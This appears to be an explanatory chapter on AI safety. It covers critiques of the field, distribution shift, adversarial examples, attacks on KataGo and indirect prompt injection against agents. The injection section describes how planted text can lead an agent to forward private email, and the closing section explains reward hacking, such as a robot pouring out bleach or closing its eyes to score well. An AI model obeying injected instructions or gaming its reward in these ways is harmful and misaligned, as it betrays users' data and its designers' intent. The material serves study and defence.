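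A crash on 7 May 2016 counts against the prediction. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Tesla had sold a brittle system to the public, and the driver had relied on it. The crash shows that a product can reach the road before it is robust, though a single case can't show how common such reliance is.

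### Where the critics say accidents come from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examine real cases, including the Williston crash, of three of the five problems. They conclude that the causes lay in organisations and users as much as in models.

For safe exploration, they chose Tesla and Uber, which both improved their software with data from cars on public roads and so exposed other road users to the risk. In both companies' fatal crashes, they argue, a safety measure existed but people did not use it effectively. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car at any time. Investigators named overreliance on automation as a key cause and found that the car's method of monitoring the driver's attention did not work well. At Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, managers could review their safety drivers' behavior but rarely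 did.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed subscribers' viewing records, and subscribers sued. Raji and Dobbe point out that talk of unintended side effects assumes a system's designers mean well, although they may knowingly accept harm to other people.

Their example for oversight is IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital closed the programme before any doctor had trusted the tool with a real patient.

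Not all of these cases fit their categories. Netflix chose to release the records, so they were not exposed as a side effect of an AI system's task. Watson's weakness did not lead to an accident because doctors refused to rely on Watson, a rare example of people behaving as the reassuring argument predicts. The two car crashes are stronger evidence, because in both the model made a mistake and the safeguards meant to catch it also failed.

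Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the criticism to the whole field. The title combines Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety with AUC, a common measure of a model's performance. They draw on Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and other disasters, and argue that AI developers are repeating six familiar mistakes:

- underestimating risks
- rewarding growth over safety
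- working in a permanent rush
- suppressing bad news
- assuming that safe components make a safe system
- leaving operators to take the blame

In one example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences, and fatal crashes followed.

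Kroll and colleagues regard benchmark scores, alignment training and filters as properties of components. They consider such work necessary but argue that it cannot show that a deployed system is safe. They also reject concern about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from risks in real systems.

### What a defender of the technical agendas can answer

The agendas did not claim to cover every kind of harm. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, and presented accidents as one further problem. People in the field still disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses the simple view that any project meant to reduce harm from AI counts, which would include the Netflix case. It finds this view in tension with the common habits of defining the field by catastrophes from future systems and treating it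 as a branch of safety engineering.

The technical categories also help explain some of the critics' own cases. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care, based on their past healthcare costs. Black patients in the United States have lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias and still missed this. In the terms of *Concrete Problems*, they had chosen the wrong objective, and a reviewer who knew that category would have known to check the objective.

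Kroll and colleagues say that people generally make ineffective backups for automation, because someone who isn't in active control loses track of the situation. A defender can also use this finding against them. If it is right, organisations can't rely on human attention alone, and it becomes more important for a model to detect when it can't handle a situation.

Technical researchers have also widened their scope. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich defines robustness to include surviving operators' errors and breakdowns in human teams. He draws on studies of organisations with good safety records, such as air traffic control. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the successor to *Concrete Problems* and shares two authors with it, Steinhardt and John Schulman. It responds partly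 to the arrival of large-scale models and groups safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which means reducing hazards in how people deploy a system.

These replies do not settle who should have the power to stop a release. Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the cold made it more dangerous. Kroll and colleagues recount that pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. More research on the seals might have strengthened the engineers' case, but it would not have given them the authority to delay the launch.

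## Why do systems fail without warning when conditions change?

People who run a machine-learning system often don't know that conditions have changed, because the system keeps producing answers in the same format and often with the same confidence. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger, by contrast, knew that the morning was unusually cold. The mathematics of distribution shift explains how a machine-learning system's failures under changed conditions can go unnoticed even when someone is monitoring its inputs.

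### Two distributions and two demands

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". A distribution gives the probability of each combination of x and y. Developers train and test a model on examples from a training distribution, p₀, and users run it on inputs from a deployment distribution, p*. A test score estimates the error rate under p₀, but users need to know the error rate under p*.

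*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts distribution shifts by cause. In selection bias, the training inputs don't represent the ones users supply, as when developers train a model on photographs of chairs and users give it paintings of them. In spurious correlation, the model relies on an incidental pattern that later changes, such as the air bubbles on Dietterich's microscope slides. In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, as when a disease becomes more common.

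Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well most of the time when conditions differ from those in training, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings get noisy speech wrong with high confidence. If a recogniser flagged its doubtful transcripts, people could catch more of its mistakes, even though it would still make just as many.

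### A detector by day and by night

Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of day images and 20% of night images. Day images make up 90% of its training and test data, so its test error is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

A delivery company then installs it in vans that do half their driving at night. The error rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The detector is no worse in the dark than it was before, but it now spends more time there.

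A developer who knows the new mix can predict this rise without labelling any new images. The usual method assumes covariate shift, which means that inputs may become more or less common but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same:

p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Each test image then counts in proportion to its importance weight:

w(x) = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

The weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, for a day image and 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, for a night image. In a test set of 1,000 images, the detector makes 9 errors on the 900 day images and 20 on the 100 night images. The weighted total is 9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 105 errors per 1,000 images, so the correct error rate is 10.5%. Developers can use the same weights in training to make the model learn more from night images.

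The estimate becomes less reliable as the two distributions differ more. If only one of 1,000 test images showed a night scene, its weight would be 500. The predicted error would be about 0.5% if the detector got that image right and about 50.5% if not.

The method can't handle snow if the training and test data contain none, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero and there are no labelled snow images to count. Suppose snow makes up 10% of the vans' driving, with the rest split evenly between clear days and clear nights. The clear conditions contribute 9.45 percentage points to the overall error rate, and snow could add anything from 0 to 10 more.

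### Why the failure is silent

An operator needs correct labels for images from deployment to test the covariate-shift assumption. Operators usually have few, since they often buy a detector so that people don't have to examine every image. Unlabelled images can show that p(x) has changed, but not whether p(y|x) has.

For example, a dark upright shape at the kerb might nearly always be a post in the city where the developers collected their data, but often a person waiting for a bus in the vans' city. Such images could look alike and be equally common in both places, so a monitor that checks brightness or weather would raise no alarm. The error rate estimated from the weights would still be 10.5%, even though the true rate was higher.

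Researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for doing this on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods work for some shifts, such as artificial image corruption, but not across the full range of complex real-world shifts.

Labelling a random sample from deployment is more dependable. In a sample of 500 images from the vans, a checker would find about 52 errors, rather than the 15 or so that the original test score implied. The company would have to repeat the check because conditions can change again.

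### The ImageNet re-test

One experiment shows how easily a shift can escape notice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set with no shift from the original. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source. They then paid online workers to select those showing the named object, using instructions closely based on the original ones. The final set had 10,000 images, enough to keep random sampling error to about one percentage point.

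Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The best model's top prediction was right for 83% of the old images and 72% of the new ones.

Models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test images as on the old ones, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If the scores had dropped because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To examine this, they built three test sets from the same pool based on each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its class.

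| How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in first-guess accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest-frequency images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest.

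Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so some doubtful images got high frequencies by luck, and the new set was harder than it appeared. After new measurements and a correction, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The classifiers were less brittle than the first result suggested, because workers were also less likely to accept many of the new images. Even so, a careful team trying to copy a distribution had missed a difference that accounted for about eight points.

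### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model, sold by the software company Epic, that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

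*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

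Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The gap had other causes besides the change of patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The two evaluations defined the outcome y differently, so even the same patients could have produced a different score. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they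 already suspect an infection, so this input can help predict sepsis in old records without giving doctors much warning.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital could therefore learn little from one published AUC about how well the model would work on its own wards.

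In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. All four sites had adjusted the model locally, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the adjustment. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

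### What image models now handle

Developers have dealt with many older shifts by making p₀ much broader. Large vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blur, snow and compression. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) argues that the standard corruption tests therefore no longer measure how these models cope with anything new. It introduces six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The 58 vision models tested did much worse on these than on the older corruptions. People also found them hard, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, whereas people had usually done better than models in earlier studies of this kind.

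Some ordinary changes to an image can sharply lower a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models that answer questions about images. On its more visual test, severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, but a faint blur like that of frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the image lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Flipping the image upside down lowered it more than 39 of the 42 distortions did at their strongest setting.

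Most mild distortions lower these models' scores by a point or less, so a spot check could easily miss the harmful ones. For example, an engineer might worry about dark photographs but not suspect that the software that resizes them could cause errors.

### Robots and agents

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track a little, human champions easily outperformed it.

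Newer robot systems have a similar weakness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot-control models on tabletop tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Their success rates under normal conditions ranged from 64% to 98.5%. When something changed during a task, such as an object moving or a camera failing, success rates fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The strongest model's rate fell from 98.5% to 81.8%.

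Most of the 17 models coped well with reworded instructions. But after a single change to how the robot's actions were timed or carried out, 15 of them succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two still succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. Some models also made the usual grasping movement after the target object was gone, giving no sign that anything was wrong.

Software agents face a further difficulty because their own actions change the conditions they work in, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes. If a coding agent moves a file early in a job, every later step takes place in a slightly different project. The tools an agent calls can also change, and the notes in its memory can become outdated.

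Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents got worse when requests, tools or subject areas changed, whether they had learned from worked examples or from rewards. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several tools for the same job and secretly changed which ones were reliable partway through a session. Some agents settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, while the most advanced models kept using them alongside the others.

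Agents may also fail to prepare for a change that a person would expect. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed the finances of a simulated company for 132 months. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when business conditions worsened. By then, the human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most agents still had about the $15 million they started with. The one agent that saved on a similar scale, the small model Qwen3.5-9B, survived the downturn.

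All these agents did worse at their tasks. An agent might instead keep its skills in new conditions but use them for a goal nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Since developers can't train for every shift, they also try to screen out unfamiliar inputs, as Dietterich suggested. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual each input seems and flags those beyond a threshold. One common method bases the score on the model's confidence in its answer. Another bases it on how far the input's features, the internal values the model uses to work out its answer, are from those of the training examples.

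*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detection methods based on a model's features or its uncertainty do not measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may learn only the features that separate them, and so confidently label an aeroplane as a dog. It may also be unsure about a blurry photograph of an ordinary cat, even though the photograph belongs to the training distribution.

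In one experiment, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it produced similar features for both. A standard distance method scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two in the harder sets, so no method using those features could have caught every unfamiliar image. Using only the most relevant features improved detection by more than ten points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked less well for others. Larger models and extra training on unusual examples did not remove the problem.

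A detector can still help with shifts its developers anticipate. For the vans, they could collect snow images and train a separate classifier to recognise snow. This approach would not help with floods or smoke unless they thought of those too.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing. In 1,000 images from the vans, half of them taken at night, the detector makes about 5 errors by day and 100 by night. If it abstained on every night image, only the daytime errors would remain, but a person or another system would have to handle the other 500 images. It would be better for the detector to abstain only on the night images it was likely to get wrong. That requires its confidence to track its accuracy, a property called calibration.

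How people score a model affects whether abstaining pays. If a correct answer earns one point and both a mistake and an abstention earn nothing, guessing can only help. If a mistake costs k points instead, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Language models have often answered when they should have abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and training models to reason through problems made them 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training was supposed to help.

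*When Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar tendency in a medical test. Researchers removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and let models choose "insufficient information". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose that option most often, but in only 38% of cases. GPT-5, a later model, chose a wrong answer in 81%. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5's result suggests that greater capability alone won't ensure that they do.

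Some evidence suggests that models have useful information about their limits but fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often don't say that a problem can't be solved. Better training might therefore draw out warnings that the models could already give.

Training a model to abstain more can also make it less useful. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests small, openly available models on things that don't exist. Gemma 3 made up an answer 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7%. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, where a user might have wanted an answer.

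## How can a small or odd input defeat a strong system?

Distribution shift makes systems fail by accident. An attacker can instead search for inputs that a system gets wrong, and may find them even if they almost never occur in normal use.

### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked. For example, they got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

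Random noise did much less damage than changes chosen for a particular network. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left a network 51% accurate, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data. In one test, digits altered to fool one small network caused another to misclassify 20% of them, while slightly stronger random noise caused it no errors. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

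### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the simplest kind of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. The total shift is

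ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. The score then shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255 ≈ 5.9

although no pixel visibly changes. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic formula, moving from −3 to +2.9 raises the probability of the wrong answer from about 5% to about 95%.

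Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues treated a network as linear around each image and shifted every pixel in the direction that this approximation predicted would most increase the error. A digit classifier then got 89.4% of the images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The shifts were a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible, but people could still read the digits.

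Later evidence counts against part of this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks are linear between an image and its altered version, and found that they were not. They were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic still shows how a large effect can come from many small changes, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

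### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. As a formula, they look for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every change in δ no larger than ε

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is for an input x whose correct answer is y. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The two steps alternate because each new version of the model has new weak points.

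In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, this training reduced a digit classifier's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained classifier was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Averaging the answers of several networks helped much less. Dietterich had suggested combining methods that fail in different places, but twelve networks trained from different random starting points still got 91.1% of altered images wrong when the attack targeted the whole group.

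Developers can't compute the most damaging input change exactly for a large network, so they approximate it, and a better search may find damaging changes that they missed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. It didn't in one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, where ordinary error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, but Gilmer and colleagues cite 11 papers on defences that increased it. Suppose a defence adds c percentage points to ordinary error and removes g points from error under attack. It reduces total error only if attackers supply more than

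c ÷ (c + g)

of all inputs. If it costs 2 points and saves 38, the break-even share is 5%. In a comparison of image models that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, it was 7.1%. A company might accept a higher ordinary error rate if the errors under attack would be much more costly.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether much greater skill removes the vulnerability, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

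Wang and colleagues trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

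Another adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

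The adversary beat KataGo but was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning also gave little warning. They were typically above 99% for most of the game, and often changed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

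### Later attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

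Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further defences. One of these put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced the type of network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the problem. Adversaries trained against each defended program found a new version of the ring attack every time:

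| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It got the program to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

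The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the 65% win rate in the table dropped to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. It also reports that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program. But after nine rounds, another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, still beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, though in only 4% at 4,096.

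These results show that superhuman average skill does not ensure good play in the worst case. KataGo had mostly met opponents that played as it did, so its training did little to teach it to judge rings of stones that such opponents rarely build. Amateurs can learn to handle these positions easily. Go should also favour defenders, because players have few legal moves and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates may not carry over to other systems.

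### Do real attackers need tiny changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that much of the research on adversarial images had little to do with security. More than 50 papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing example of a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change.

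Researchers often warned that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car miss it. An attacker who wants a crash could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Similarly, spammers write their messages from scratch and don't care whether they resemble some earlier email.

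A defence against tiny changes may not help against attackers like these. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background around each digit, leaving the digit readable, the model got every image wrong. Drawing a line at random across the image typically caused an error within about six tries. An attacker could also submit ordinary images until the model got one wrong, which is easier if the defence raises the error rate on ordinary images.

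Ian Goodfellow, one of the reviewers, partly disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models.

The objection is strong against research that measures only tiny changes, but it doesn't show that adversarial inputs are harmless. Gilmer and colleagues themselves put no limit on the size of the change. Systems that read text from strangers now routinely receive adversarial inputs.

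### Instructions hidden in text

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions for an AI system into material the system will read while working for somebody else. Hidden text in a résumé is a simple example. An agent that can read and send email might forward private messages to an attacker if an email tells it to. The instructions needn't resemble a normal message, because the user may never read them.

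The company Gray Swan worked with labs and government institutes to run a public competition testing AI agents against indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use.

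Attack success rates depend heavily on the test, and also on the setting. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), they ranged from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one coding test, but that a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards.

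Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a weaker open model was less vulnerable than the GPT models partly because it overlooked the planted text. A system that reads more carefully and can do more also gives an attacker more opportunities.

Developers have nevertheless made considerable progress. In Anthropic's test of its Claude models without added safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Safeguards around the model also help. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, adding them reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved.

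One reason to doubt a defence is that attackers can adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against an automated attacker that does this. Filters that look for malicious text are weak because the attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through. The defences that worked best restrict where an agent may get the details of an action. For example, a payment system might accept a recipient only from the user, not from an email. This rule works even if the email misleads the agent, but it makes it harder for a user to have the agent pay an emailed invoice.

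### Why average failure rates mislead

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while attacks succeed much more easily in others.

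Attacks succeed less often against newer models, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. Anthropic reports that in a Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In a harder coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With safeguards on, 0.39% of the attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 11 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker had practised on those scenarios, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

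Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it, for example by sending the same email to a thousand people whose agents read their inboxes. No person has to search for the weakness, since training can find and exploit errors in a learned reward model. An attack can greatly raise a system's failure rate, as it did with KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness with the ring before they did. People had hardly noticed the failure in years of normal play, but it occurred in 97% of games against one opponent. Gilmer and colleagues cite an even more extreme result on artificial data, where an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs.

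Let q be the failure rate on ordinary inputs, a the share of inputs that come from attackers, and s the share of those that succeed. The overall failure rate is

(1 − a) × q + a × s

Suppose a system fails on one ordinary input in a million, attackers supply one input in a thousand, and half of their inputs work. The system then fails about once in 2,000 uses, 500 times as often as a test on ordinary inputs would suggest. Before release, a developer can estimate the fraction of attackers' inputs that will work. But the fraction of inputs that come from attackers depends partly on what they stand to gain, so it may rise when a company gives the same system access to money or private records.

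## Why do systems exploit flaws in their rewards?

Reward hacking doesn't require an attacker, because training itself can find flaws in the reward. Reinforcement learning tries many kinds of behaviour and strengthens whatever scores well. If a flaw lets some useless behaviour score well, training tends to strengthen that behaviour too, because nothing in the process identifies the flaw.

### Where the loopholes come from

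A designer might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more. Bleach is easier to measure than cleanliness, so the designer rewards the robot for the amount it uses. Suppose the robot normally uses a cup per room. As long as it uses bleach only to clean, ten cups mean ten clean rooms. But pouring ten cups down the drain earns the same reward in a few seconds. Bleach use was a good measure because the robot had no reason to use bleach except to clean, but the reward gave it another reason. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

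The bleach example comes from Amodei and colleagues, who list Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. Another source is that an agent usually can't fully observe whether its goal has been met. Whether the office is clean doesn't depend on what the robot's camera shows, but the reward has to depend on something the robot can detect, so the robot can increase its reward by closing its eyes. Designers can in theory always write an equivalent reward in terms of what the robot sees and does, but such a reward often involves long-term dependencies that make it too complicated to use.

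Complexity also creates loopholes. Bigger programs have more bugs, and an agent with more available strategies is more likely to have one that exploits a flaw in its reward. In principle, an agent playing Super Mario can run any code from inside the game, presumably including code that raises its score.

Some goals, such as giving helpful answers, are too abstract to capture in a simple formula, so developers train a neural network to score how well an agent meets them. Like other neural networks, this one is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and training may lead the agent to answers that the network wrongly scores very highly.

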